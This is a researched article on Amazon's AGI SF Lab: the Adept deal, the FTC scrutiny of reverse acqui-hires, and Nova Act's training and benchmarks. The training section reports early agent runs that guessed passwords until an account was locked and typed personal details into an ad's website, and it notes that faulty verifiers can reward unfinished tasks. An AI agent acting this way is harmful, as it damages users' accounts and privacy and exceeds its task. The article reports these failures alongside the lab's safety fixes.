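# Amazon's AGI SF Lab, 2024 to 2026: the AI agents lab built from the Adept team

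## Adept, the June 2024 deal and the founding of the lab

Amazon's AGI SF Lab was a research group in San Francisco that built AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software instead of only answering in text. Amazon announced the lab in December 2024 and put David Luan in charge. Luan had been chief executive of Adept, a startup that made agents for office work, and the lab's first members also came from Adept. The lab's first major release was Nova Act, an agent that works in a web browser, which Amazon unveiled in March 2025. Luan left in February 2026. In July 2026 the news outlet The Information reported that Amazon was closing the San Francisco site, and an Amazon spokesperson confirmed the closure to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site.

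An AI agent can open recruiting software, find a job candidate and move them on to the next interview round, whereas a chatbot can tell the recruiter how to do it. Such agents are usually built around a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can use to build many different products. Amazon introduced its own family of foundation models, called Nova, in the same month as the lab.

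AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (Millward, 2026) describes as a theoretical AI that understands, learns and applies knowledge just as a human does. AGI was also the name of an Amazon division, set up in 2023, that built the company's own models. The lab belonged to that division, so the "AGI" in its name referred to the division as much as to the goal of building such an AI.

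### Adept's agents

Luan started Adept in 2022 with a group that included Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two Google researchers who had helped invent the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind most of today's language models. Luan had earlier been chief executive of Dextro, a deep learning company, and director of AI at Axon, according to CRN's *Amazon AI Lab Head, Nova Act Creator And Former OpenAI Exec Departs*. He then spent about three years at OpenAI in charge of research and engineering (accounts of his exact title differ). There he helped ship the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, according to Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022). After that he led Google's large language model effort for a little over a year.

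The idea for the company came out of the work at Google. When Adept launched publicly in April 2022, with $65 million from investors, it explained that Luan, Vaswani and Parmar had been training ever bigger Transformers and had found that models like GPT-3 could write well but could not do anything in other software. Luan proposed training a model to use every software tool that people use. He also claimed that "true general intelligence requires Transformers that can act", which the company repeated that September when it introduced its first large model, ACT-1. Adept's *ACT-1* (2022) argues that general intelligence is most clearly framed as the ability to do any task that a person could do at a computer.

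*A wave of A.I. experts left Google, DeepMind, and Meta* (Kahn, 2022) describes a much more modest early demonstration. A user typed a request for the name and population of every country, and the software pulled the figures from a database into a table. The user asked for a bar chart, which came out crowded, and then for only the six most populous countries, but the labels still overlapped. When the user wrote that the x axis was hard to read and asked for a fix, the software angled the labels, although nobody had told it how to solve the problem. Luan called this climbing "the ladder of abstraction", meaning that each instruction could leave more of the method to the machine. Vaswani hoped that a user would eventually be able to ask how a company was losing its customers and get back a finished report.

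By November 2023 Adept had a working web agent, which it opened to the public as an experiment called Workflows (Adept, 2023). Its model, ACT-2, took the screen's pixels as input and produced the coordinates to click and the keys to press. Developers usually automate software by connecting programs through APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another, but this takes separate work for every tool. An agent that works from the screen image needs no such connection, and it can also operate pages like Bing Maps, which draw their content on a canvas and leave little text or code for a conventional script to use.

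A user taught Workflows a task as a series of actions such as "click" and "type", ran them one at a time to test them, and then let the whole series run with each step visible. In one of Adept's examples, the agent opened invoices attached to emails, extracted the invoice numbers and totals, and entered them into accounting software. Adept acknowledged that Workflows often needed careful prompting and worked better on some sites than on others. The company reported reliability above 95% for its enterprise customers but didn't explain how it had measured this. It had worked directly with those customers to get their workflows running, so a new user on an unfamiliar site could not expect the same reliability. Adept designed the product for human supervision, saying it was concerned about the safety of fully autonomous agents.

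Adept also trained its own models and released two small ones, Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, for anyone to use. ACT-2 was a fine-tuned member of the Fuyu family. Three co-founders whom Amazon later hired, Erich Elsen, Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye, co-wrote the Adept blog posts that announced the two releases, so people who were about to leave held a good part of the company's knowledge of how to train such models.

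Training models of this kind is expensive. Adept (2023) announced in March of that year that it had raised a further $350 million in a round led by General Catalyst and Spark Capital, with Microsoft and Nvidia also taking part. That brought its total funding to about $415 million, at a reported valuation of at least $1 billion. Parmar had told Kahn in mid-2022 to expect a basic product with customers within months, but Parmar and Vaswani left at the end of that year to start another company, Essential AI. Garfinkle and Goldman (2024) reported in *AI startup Adept has been in talks with Microsoft, sources say* that Adept was still struggling to win major commercial customers by June 2024. Two of their sources said Adept had signed a term sheet with Microsoft for a deal other than a standard acquisition. Microsoft replied that it had no intention of buying any part of the company. Adept had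 also talked to Meta, which decided against a deal. The team went to Amazon ten days after Garfinkle and Goldman's report.

### The deal of 28 June 2024

When one company buys another, it pays the owners for their shares and gets everything, including the staff, technology, contracts and debts. If the buyer mainly wants the staff, people in the technology industry call the purchase an "acqui-hire". In a reverse acqui-hire, a large company offers jobs to a startup's leaders and many of its employees and pays the startup to license its technology, without buying the startup itself. The startup's owners keep their shares, but the company has lost most of the people who made it valuable.

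Microsoft had made a similar deal three months earlier, when it hired most of the researchers and engineers at the chatbot startup Inflection AI and paid about $650 million for a licence. A Microsoft spokesperson said at the time that the payment would compensate Inflection's investors and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets. Critics thought the deal was meant to avoid antitrust review, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating it. The FTC later questioned Amazon about Adept as well.

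The terms of Amazon's deal became public on 28 June 2024, largely through a staff memo by Rohit Prasad, who led the AGI organisation. GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept to boost tech giant's AGI team* reproduces the memo in full. Luan moved to Amazon with four co-founders: Elsen, Odena, Nye and Kelsey Szot. Most of the others who moved joined them in AGI Autonomy, a new team under Luan, while a few product designers went to the devices division. Luan also took over an existing Amazon group that used foundation models to automate work processes. Amazon also licensed Adept's agent technology, its family of multimodal models (models that handle images as well as text) and a few datasets. The licence was non-exclusive, so Adept could keep using the technology and license it to others.

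Accounts differ on how many people moved. Amazon said around 20 people remained at Adept. *Amazon Onboards Adept*, a newsletter article on the deal, says Amazon hired two thirds of the staff, which would mean roughly 40 people out of 60 if 20 stayed. GeekWire counted about 100 Adept employees on LinkedIn, which would put the share closer to four fifths. Adept declined to give its headcount. The lower total seems safer, since LinkedIn profiles are often out of date and it fits later descriptions of "several dozen" Adept people at the lab.

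Adept explained the deal by saying that building both general intelligence and a product for businesses "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models". It did not present itself as in trouble, and the same post, which MediaPost's *Amazon Hires Founders From Enterprise AI Startup To Support 'AGI' Team* quoted at more length, mentioned "happy beta customers" and automating workflows with up to dozens of steps. But customers still in beta two years after launch bring in little revenue, and without revenue Adept needed investors to pay for the next round of training, so its explanation and the reports of weak sales probably describe the same problem.

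Amazon agreed to pay a licence fee but declined to disclose the terms, according to Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024). Five weeks later, Albergotti (2024) reported some of the figures in *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back after Amazon hires startup's top talent*, citing people briefed on the matter. Adept, which had been valued at $1 billion, would receive around $25 million, and its investors would roughly recover the $414 million they had put in. Amazon did not pay the investors directly. The co-founders did not want them to lose money, so they arranged to repay them from what Amazon had paid, and Luan oversaw the process. The sum of the two figures is not a reliable total for Amazon's outlay, because Adept may still have had cash of its own.

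Albergotti argued that Adept had three assets, its people, its sales business and its models, and that Amazon wanted only the people. Prasad gave the licence more weight in his memo, saying he expected it to speed up Amazon's own plans for agents. Luan's later account falls between the two. On leaving Amazon, he wrote that his team there had "scaled up the agent training recipes we invented at Adept". Such recipes combine technology that a company can license with know-how that moves with the staff, and Amazon had secured both.

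After the deal, Adept kept its name, owners and models. Zach Brock, until then head of engineering, became chief executive, and Tim Weingarten stayed on as head of product. The company stopped pursuing general intelligence and planned to sell agent products built on its existing models. On 23 August 2024, the product team described the Adept Workflow Language, a custom language in which users could write out web tasks for Adept's models to perform. As of December 2024, the company's blog had no newer posts.

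### The founding announcement

In December 2024, Luan and Pieter Abbeel announced the AGI SF Lab on an Amazon research site. Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, had also joined Amazon that year through a licence-and-hire deal, with Covariant, a robotics startup he had co-founded. Elsen, one of the five Adept co-founders, had left by then.

Luan and Abbeel first asked the lab to develop the basic capabilities behind useful agents "that can take actions in the digital and physical worlds". They wanted agents to learn from human feedback, correct course partway through a task and infer what a user wants. They were most excited about combining large language models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and developers reward the outcomes they want. They also listed work on learned world models, which predict the results of actions, and on extending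 agents to physical settings, Abbeel's field. Much of this continued Adept's programme. Vaswani had talked about learning from human feedback in 2022, and the announcement described the lab's agents as using the tools people use, such as web browsers.

Luan and Abbeel planned to keep the lab small. They were looking for "a few dozen" people to add to the Adept team, and they argued that a lean group would leave more computing power for each researcher. They wanted people who had trained leading models, but also newcomers from physics, mathematics or quantitative finance, whatever their level of experience. They promised the agility of a startup with the resources of Amazon. Those resources addressed the problem that had ended the Adept team's independence, but agility was harder to guarantee. Parmar had told Kahn in 2022 that one reason for leaving Google was that AI research there served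 existing products and did not create new kinds.

Press accounts have often given the lab a grander purpose than Luan and Abbeel did when they announced it. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024) presented the hires as a step towards AI "that can think like a human". After the closure, The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab, and quit a race it never led* described a team set up "to chase human-level AI" and, later in the article, described one whose job was to make agents more useful to businesses. The second description is much closer to Luan and Abbeel's announcement, which uses "AGI" only in the names of the lab and its parent team and does not mention human-level AI.

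Still, some evidence supports the view that the lab was meant to pursue general intelligence. Prasad had welcomed the Adept team as a help in Amazon's "quest to achieving AGI", and Luan told GeekWire before the launch of Nova Act that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence". Adept had defined general intelligence as the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer. By that definition, an agent that gets steadily better at office work is progress towards general intelligence, so Luan could pursue both aims at once. The announcement gives less support to the idea that Amazon built the lab to compete for the most capable general model, because the wider AGI organisation was already building Amazon's general models and the lab's agents were to build on that work.

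## Antitrust scrutiny of the Adept deal

Amazon hired most of Adept's staff and licensed its technology, but left the company with its existing owners. US companies must report large acquisitions to the government before closing them, and a deal made up of job offers and a non-exclusive licence may not count as an acquisition. Within two weeks, three senators accused Amazon of structuring the deal this way to avoid antitrust review, and by mid-July 2024 the FTC was asking Amazon about the deal.

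### What companies have to report

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce it. For decades companies could close a merger without telling either agency, which then had to go to court to split up businesses that had already combined. Advocates of a reporting law compared splitting up merged companies to unscrambling an omelette, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* (2026). Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act in 1976 so that the agencies could review large deals before they closed.

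Companies planning a deal first determine whether it is an acquisition under the Act. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* explains that the Act covers purchases of voting shares, controlling interests in businesses that are not corporations, and assets.

Whether a deal must be reported also depends on the value of what the buyer is getting. For 2024 the FTC raised the minimum for reporting from $111.4 million to $119.5 million. The new figure took effect on 6 March, so it applied when Amazon made its deal with Adept that June. Above $478 million, companies had to file whatever their size, according to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Announces New HSR Thresholds*. Between the two figures, they had to file only if they were large enough. A target that was not a manufacturer had to have at least $23.9 million in total assets or $239 million in annual sales, according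 to Jones Day's *U.S. Merger Notification Threshold Increases to $119.5 Million* (2024).

If a deal meets these tests and no exemption applies, both companies notify the two agencies and wait, usually for 30 days, before closing. One agency reviews the deal and can demand more documents through a "second request", which usually extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. If the agency concludes that the deal would break the Clayton Act, it can ask a federal court to block the deal before the companies combine.

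Hiring people does not trigger any of this, even if they are a company's most important employees. A non-exclusive licence does not trigger it either, whatever the buyer pays, because the FTC office that runs the reporting system has long held that such a licence is not an asset. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026), a law firm's article on these deals, explains both points. An exclusive licence is closer to a sale because the company granting it gives up its own use of the technology, which it would keep under a non-exclusive one.

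FTC staff have interpreted "non-exclusive" broadly. When a lawyer asked about a licence that barred the owner from licensing anyone else but still let it make the products itself, they agreed that the licence was non-exclusive. This advice was informal, and the office can change its position. For example, the FTC has withdrawn earlier advice that special dividends could never be a way of avoiding a filing.

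### The rule against avoidance

Under a separate regulation, 16 CFR 801.90, if companies arrange a transaction "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the filing requirement, the agencies disregard the arrangement and apply the Act to the substance of the deal. In one of the examples the FTC (2010) printed with the rule, a company splits the sale of a chain of twenty hardware stores into five contracts of $12 million each and closes them on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but under the rule they count as one sale, which is large enough.

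After a case against Canon and Toshiba, FTC staff explained how they apply the rule. They ask whether the companies chose the deal's structure for a benefit that comes from avoiding or delaying a filing. If the benefit depends on skipping the filing, a good business reason for the deal is not a defence. The substance of the deal must also be something that companies have to report, so a bad motive alone is not a violation.

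Toshiba wanted to sell its medical subsidiary before its financial year ended in March 2016, which left no time for an antitrust review. A company created for the deal bought all the voting shares for $900, while Canon paid roughly $6 billion for a single non-voting share and options to buy the rest. Neither purchase was formally reportable. The agencies alleged that Canon had really bought the subsidiary that March, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million to settle.

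It was the only case the agencies brought under the rule this century, according to *The HSR rollercoaster*, a June 2026 review by the law firm A&O Shearman. That leaves little precedent for a deal in which the buyer never takes the target's shares. HSF Kramer argues that hiring combined with a non-exclusive licence should not normally break the rule, since there is no front company and no series of steps that would have been reportable as a single transaction. It accepts one exception, where the licence is non-exclusive only in name, for instance if the licensor dissolves after granting it and nobody else can use the technology.

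### How the rules apply to Adept

On its face, Amazon's deal needed no filing, because Amazon hired people and took a non-exclusive licence, and neither requires one under the FTC's long-standing approach. Filings are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether Amazon made one. However, the senators who complained about the deal wrote that its structure had allowed Amazon to avoid filing.

Rule 801.90 makes the question harder, since the agencies could argue that Amazon had in substance bought Adept's business. The price would then matter. A&O Shearman puts the deal at about $330 million. Albergotti's figures, the $414 million that investors had put in and the $25 million for Adept, total $439 million, although some of that money may have been Adept's own. Both totals are between $119.5 million and $478 million, so Adept's size would matter too. Adept was still looking for major customers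 and is unlikely to have had $239 million in sales, so the answer would probably depend on whether it had $23.9 million in assets. Its $1 billion valuation does not settle this, because a valuation reflects what investors expect a company to become. Adept has not published how much of its investors' money was left after two years of training models.

The agencies would also need to know why the two companies chose this structure. Emails or board papers showing that Amazon had considered an ordinary purchase and dropped it to avoid a review would be strong evidence under the FTC staff's test. A tax reason or a wish to avoid taking on Adept's debts would suggest that the companies were not trying to avoid a review. The structure may not have been Amazon's idea, since Adept had reportedly signed a term sheet with Microsoft for something other than a standard acquisition.

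Adept kept around 20 people and described a new product feature two months after the deal, so it was not the empty shell described in HSF Kramer's exception. It is less clear whether a licence to its technology would have been much use to anyone but Amazon. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argued in 2026, about a similar deal between Nvidia and the chip company Groq, that a licence is worth less to other companies once the engineers who would have kept improving the technology have left. The full contract would show whether Amazon had restricted what Adept could do with its models, and Adept's later dealings would show whether it found other licensees.

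### The senators' letter of July 2024

Senators Ron Wyden, Peter Welch and Elizabeth Warren (2024) wrote to the heads of the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division on 11 July. They alleged that Amazon had hired Adept's employees and "in the process, effectively acquired the company". They cited a report that "close to 66%" of the staff had moved, and asked the FTC to investigate the deal on the same basis as Microsoft's deal with Inflection.

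The senators also saw a conflict of interest. Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic, and Adept had been competing with Anthropic to build large, general-purpose models. The senators did not spell out the harm, but they were presumably concerned that Amazon now employed the people behind one competitor while it stood to profit from the success of another, and so might have less reason to make the two compete hard.

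This argument is weaker because Adept still had no successful commercial product and was not a serious competitor when the deal was made. The deal mostly removed competition that Adept might have offered later, which is harder to prove. Amazon was also building its own general models and had good reason to put the team to work.

The rest of the letter was about the whole industry. The senators wrote that three companies, including Amazon, controlled 70% of cloud computing, and that AI startups often had to rent computing power from much larger competitors. They feared that large companies would take over or eliminate promising startups one at a time by investing in them, buying them or hiring their staff.

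Adept said it made the deal to avoid the fundraising its models required, which supports part of that picture but is also the best argument in Amazon's favour. If Adept could not raise enough, blocking the deal would not have preserved a strong competitor. Its investors might have lost most of their money, and its researchers would probably have found jobs at large AI companies anyway. Still, Adept had also talked to Microsoft and Meta, and a deal with either would have added to the concentration that worried the senators.

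The current rules also let engineers change employers without waiting a month or more for a merger review. But in a January 2026 speech quoted by WilmerHale, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned that companies may hire talented people mainly to keep them away from competitors, which he compared to buying a product in order to kill it. That concern does not fit the Adept deal well, because Amazon gave the team its own lab and released the agent the team built.

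### The FTC's inquiry

On 16 July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-FTC seeking details on Amazon deal with AI startup Adept, source says* reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for more information about the hiring and the licence. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter and did not list the FTC's questions. Amazon, Adept and the FTC declined to comment.

Reuters called the inquiry informal, meaning the FTC was gathering information but had not opened an official investigation and might never open one. Bloomberg reported in *Amazon's AI Hiring of Adept Executives Is Under US FTC Scrutiny* (2024) that the inquiry was at an early stage.

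The FTC does not appear to have announced a result. Three senators listed the inquiry in a February 2026 letter but gave no outcome. Amazon kept the team and the licence in the meantime. An informal inquiry can end without an announcement, so the lack of one does not mean that the FTC found the deal lawful.

In the same 2026 letter, the senators claimed that their letter of 11 July 2024 had prompted the inquiry. This is possible, since the press reports came five days after that letter. But neither Reuters nor Bloomberg mentioned the letter or said when the FTC first contacted Amazon, which may have been before the senators wrote. The FTC also had its own reasons to inquire. It was already investigating the Inflection deal, and in January 2024 it had begun a study of large technology companies' partnerships with AI startups, including Amazon's with Anthropic. The senators may have sped up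 the inquiry, but the public evidence does not show that they started it.

### Inflection and Covariant

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a company of 70 people, was the closest precedent. If the agencies treated that deal as a purchase at the reported price of about $650 million, it would exceed the $478 million threshold above which Inflection's size would not matter. The Adept deal was smaller, so Amazon could have had a defence based on Adept's size that was not open to Microsoft.

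Amazon used the structure again about six weeks after the Adept inquiry became public. It hired three co-founders of Covariant, the robotics company, along with about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its AI models, as GeekWire reported. The companies did not disclose the price. Covariant had more than 160 employees, so roughly 120 would have stayed, and its chief operating officer took over as chief executive. That makes it easier to argue that Covariant remained a working competitor than that Adept did. (GeekWire's article also says that about a third of Adept's staff had moved to Amazon. This conflicts with the senators' figure of 66% and may be a mix-up with the share who stayed.)

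### The FTC's review in 2026

The FTC returned to the subject under a new chair, Andrew Ferguson. He said on 16 January 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Ferguson did not think a single rule could define which of these deals companies must report, but he said the FTC might issue guidance.

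On 4 February, Senators Warren, Blumenthal and Wyden (2026) urged the FTC and the Justice Department to go further and block or reverse such deals if they broke antitrust law. They called three new deals, Meta's with Scale AI, Google's with Windsurf and Nvidia's with Groq, "de facto mergers" and cited the Adept deal as part of the same pattern. They also quoted rule 801.90, which the July 2024 letter had not mentioned.

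FTC officials soon made a similar argument in public. On 19 March, a senior staff member argued that reverse acqui-hires clearly involve acquiring assets covered by antitrust law (Koenig, *FTC Official Says 'Reverse Acquihires' Come With 'Risk'*, 2026). A week later, the agency's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). Both statements are hard to reconcile with the FTC's long-held view that a non-exclusive licence is not an asset for reporting purposes.

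The agencies were less certain on 25 March, when they asked for public comment on whether the existing rules adequately cover reverse acqui-hires. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that in practice eliminate a competitor, including some that leave the target "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies were also considering changes to how the rules treat non-exclusive licences. If they made those changes, a future deal like Adept's might need a filing without anyone having to prove that the companies meant to avoid one.

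NetChoice (2026), a trade group for internet companies, replied that any such change should go through full rulemaking, with notice and economic analysis. In February a federal court in Texas had thrown out the FTC's expanded merger reporting form because the agency had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs. A&O Shearman expects the same standard to make a rule on reverse acqui-hires hard to write.

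In May the FTC told an appeals court that it aimed to publish any proposed rule by the end of 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026). Ferguson told MLex (2026) on 18 June that the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed and was studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. Billion-dollar acqui-hires made Ferguson "a little nervous", but Ferguson also described the market for large language models as very competitive, and thought companies in it were more likely to buy technology to improve their own products than to eliminate a competitor.

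There was still no sign of a proposed rule in early December 2026, and A&O Shearman does not expect a final one before 2028. Meanwhile, the agencies can seek large penalties under existing law. *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead* (Robinson, 2026) describes a proposed $250 million penalty against the investment firm KKR for alleged filing violations, fifty times what Canon and Toshiba paid together.

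A new reporting rule would come too late to cover the Adept deal. The agencies could still challenge the deal under the Clayton Act, which also applies to completed and unreported deals, but they rarely bring such cases. A court would also have little left to separate from Amazon, because Luan has left and the San Francisco lab has closed.

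## How Nova Act was trained, how it works and how well it performed

Luan thought agents were the last piece needed for general intelligence, which he still defined much as Adept had, by what a model could do on a computer. In August 2025 he told the journalist Alex Heath, in *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race*, that chatbots fell short of general intelligence because of how companies train them. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word in existing text, so it learns what people tend to write but not, Luan argued, what actions lead to. An agent has to know, for example, that one button saves a booking and another cancels it. Luan therefore wanted agents to learn by trial and error, as DeepMind's programs had learned the board game Go by playing against themselves.

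He also saw an opening for Amazon, whose Nova models were not among the industry's best. Companies that lead the field using one training method build their systems around it, so a new method gives latecomers a chance to catch up.

Luan's other main point was that agents have to be reliable. He argued in VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act* that nobody will reuse an agent that should update a customer record but deletes the database one time in ten. Kelsey Szot, the Adept co-founder who led product work at the lab, went further in *Tune in*, an Amazon post about the lab's podcast, saying that an agent that is 80% reliable "is 0% useful". That exaggerates, because an agent that fails visibly and harmlessly one time in five can still save work. But companies want to run agents unattended, and checking every result uses up much of the time saved. The lab concentrated on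 dull, routine tasks, and Luan's target was 99% reliability.

### Training by trial and error

In the lab's reinforcement learning, a program scored each attempt at a task, and a training algorithm made the model more likely to repeat what scored highly. In *From RL to IRL*, a talk about his work at the lab, Gaurav Mishra (2026) explained that this method suits tasks with many correct routes to a result that a computer can check. For example, a program can easily check whether an account holds the right plane ticket, even though nobody could demonstrate every way of booking it.

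The lab's agents practised in "gyms", which are working imitations of travel sites, customer databases and other business software. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* (April 2026) gives two reasons for keeping them off the open web. A half-trained agent might delete data or buy something for $5,000, and real websites change without notice, so a correct series of clicks can stop working. By January 2026 the gyms covered dozens of kinds of application and thousands of tasks, according to Amazon's *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*.

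The lab called its scoring programs verifiers. When the task is to send an email, the verifier checks that the database contains exactly one new email and no other changes, not whether the agent clicked the send button. The agent learns whatever earns the reward, so a faulty verifier can teach it to leave tasks unfinished. Tasks also need to be specific. The agent learns little from "Buy a shirt", but to find the cheapest blue cotton shirt in medium it has to search, filter and compare prices across several pages.

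Trial and error was only part of Nova Act's training. *Amazon Nova Act*, a "service card" from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sets out the product's uses and limits and describes the other training stages. Amazon started with a model trained on licensed, proprietary, open-source and public data, then fine-tuned it on examples from human annotators. The version released in December 2025 used a custom form of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite model.

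A web task can take hundreds of actions, and the reward usually comes only at the end. If the agent finds the right flight but enters the wrong date of birth, a simple algorithm will discourage everything it did, including the successful search. The lab's remedies included giving partial credit for reaching milestones and limiting how much a long failed attempt could influence training. The lab also favoured tasks at which the agent currently succeeded roughly 30% to 70% of the time, because when every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the algorithm has no difference to learn from.

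The lab also found that extra training on mathematics and coding, without any web tasks, improved results on its internal web tests. In one example, where the task was to find a page of customer reviews, the agent with the extra training was more likely to work out which menus led there, while the agent without it tended to scroll up and down and give up. Amazon reported these gains only in relative terms and on its own tests, so their practical size is hard to judge.

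Mishra showed early training runs that went wrong. In one, an agent entered an expense correctly but then met a login page because its session had expired, and it guessed passwords until the site blocked the account. In another, it clicked the "Submit" button in an advertisement and began typing personal details into a different website. The lab responded by building such interruptions into the gyms and penalising dangerous actions even when the final result was right. In a later run, the agent chose the correct button and handed the login to a simulated user, but Mishra gave no figures for how often this happened.

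Amazon's accounts of the training omit the model's size, the computing power and amount of data used, and how much each technique contributed. The April 2026 post describes the lab's methods in general, without specifying which ones were used to train the model on sale. The developer software is open source, but the model and its training data are not, so outsiders cannot test Luan's belief that trial and error is the deciding factor.

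### How a booking works

Nova Act is a tool for developers, who write a program in the Python language and put plain-language instructions inside it. A hotel booking, adapted from an example in Amazon's *Nova Act SDK*, the guide to the developer software, might begin like this:

```python
nova.act("search for Houston hotels for two adults, 3 to 5 May")
nova.act("put the hotels with the best reviews first")
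address = nova.act_get("open the first hotel under $100 and give its address").response
```

When the first line runs, the software takes a screenshot of the web page and sends it to Amazon's servers with the instruction. The model identifies what the page shows and chooses the next action, such as typing "Houston" into the destination box. An automatic safety check screens the proposed action. The developer's software then carries it out through Playwright, an open-source tool for controlling browsers, and takes a new screenshot. This repeats until the model marks the instruction as finished.

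That judgement can be wrong, so developers can add their own checks. The third line returns the hotel's address to the program, which can confirm that the hotel is in Houston before continuing. The program can also send the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the user is logged in. Developers can enter passwords and card numbers directly through Playwright, so the model never sees them.

Before the payment, the program can bring in a person in two ways, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova Act User Guide* (2026). A reviewer can approve or reject the booking based on a screenshot, or a person can take control of the browser, for example to log in or solve a CAPTCHA. Each option works only if the developer has built it into the program.

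### Why developers split up tasks

In AWS's terms, a step is one cycle of reading the page and taking an action. A single instruction can run to 100 steps, but Amazon found that Nova Act worked most reliably with fewer than 30. The company advises developers to split longer tasks into several instructions.

Small error rates compound over many steps. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time at 99% per step, but only about 36% of the time at 95% per step. To complete a 20-step task 90% of the time, the agent needs a success rate of about 99.5% per step.

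Splitting the task helps because the program can check each result and repeat only the part that failed. Without retries, splitting would not change the overall success rate, since four instructions of five steps still add up to 20 steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a five-step instruction succeeds about 95% of the time. If the program catches every failure and can safely try once more, that rises to about 99.8%, and the whole task succeeds about 99% of the time instead of 82%. Retrying works for a search, but retrying a payment might book the room twice.

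Real steps are not independent, either. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better than calculated. But an agent may fail on a confusing page every time, in which case repeating the instruction won't help.

### The March 2025 tests

Amazon released Nova Act as a free research preview at the end of March 2025. Amazon published scores on three tests against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (CUA):

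| Test | What the model has to find or use | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | Text items on a page | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | Visual items on a page | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | Various web page controls | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Nova Act led both ScreenSpot tests but came last on GroundUI Web, by about two percentage points. VentureBeat reported this correctly, but The Decoder's *Nova Act is Amazon's foray into agentic AI that navigates your browser* (2025) said it had beaten its rivals on both ScreenSpot and GroundUI Web. The mistake may have come from Amazon, which claimed "best-in-class performance" on both benchmarks just above the table that contradicts it. Amazon made a similar claim later that year in *Useful, reliable agents from prototype to production*.

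Amazon ran all three models itself, mostly with simple prompts. Other prompts did not improve the rivals' scores, but Amazon acknowledged that better ones might exist.

These tests measure whether a model can find the right item on a screen, such as the control for font size. An agent needs that ability, but the tests don't measure whether it can plan a booking, recover from a mistake or stop at the right time. Amazon chose them because it wanted the basic actions to work first. It noted that leading models completed only 30% to 60% of whole tasks in a browser. It also reported scores above 90% on internal tests of date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups, but didn't give rivals' scores.

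### REAL Bench and the December 2025 release

REAL Bench is a better guide to how well agents complete whole tasks. It gives them tasks on copies of real websites and counts a task as a success only if every check on the result passes. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a compilation of results, ranks Nova Act v1.0, the December 2025 model, eighth with 63.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is first with 74.7%, and GPT-5 is just behind Nova Act with 61.8%. This does not fit well with the claim in Amazon's release announcement, *Building AI agents that actually work*, that Nova Act outperformed other models on both versions of REAL Bench and on WorkArena L1, a test of tasks in business software.

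The Stanford ranking compares models unevenly, because some results are missing and some models appear twice with very different scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode has 71.8% in one entry and 41.1% in another, a difference nearly three times the gap between Nova Act and first place. Amazon may also have compared Nova Act with fewer models. The scores suggest that Nova Act was competitive with the leading general models of 2025, but they do not show that it was the best.

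AWS opened a preview to its cloud customers in July (AWS, 2025) and began general sale on 2 December, according to its *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). Amazon (2025) advertised 90% reliability for browser workflows "built by early customers". In a blog post, AWS claimed more broadly "over 90% task reliability at scale". The narrower claim is safer because the figure, like Adept's earlier one, comes from workflows that customers had chosen and had time to adjust.

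Luan had told Heath in August that several business customers were seeing more than 95%. A wider group of customers might explain the lower figure in December, but the release announcement does not give the number of workflows or explain what counted as a success. In its service card, AWS defines success as finishing the workflow as instructed, safely and without errors that a person has to fix, and advises customers to measure reliability themselves.

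Amazon named four users at the release. The car rental company Hertz used Nova Act to test its booking system, and reported that work that had taken weeks now took hours. The password manager 1Password used one prompt to handle logins on hundreds of websites. Sola Systems, which automates office work for other companies, used it in processes that ran hundreds of thousands of times a month. Amazon's satellite internet business, Leo, had Nova Act run each software test once, then replayed the recorded actions without the AI model, which was three times faster. Luan also mentioned Navan, a business travel company that used Nova Act for bookings, and Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, which used the lab's technology to find a plumber through the website Thumbtack.

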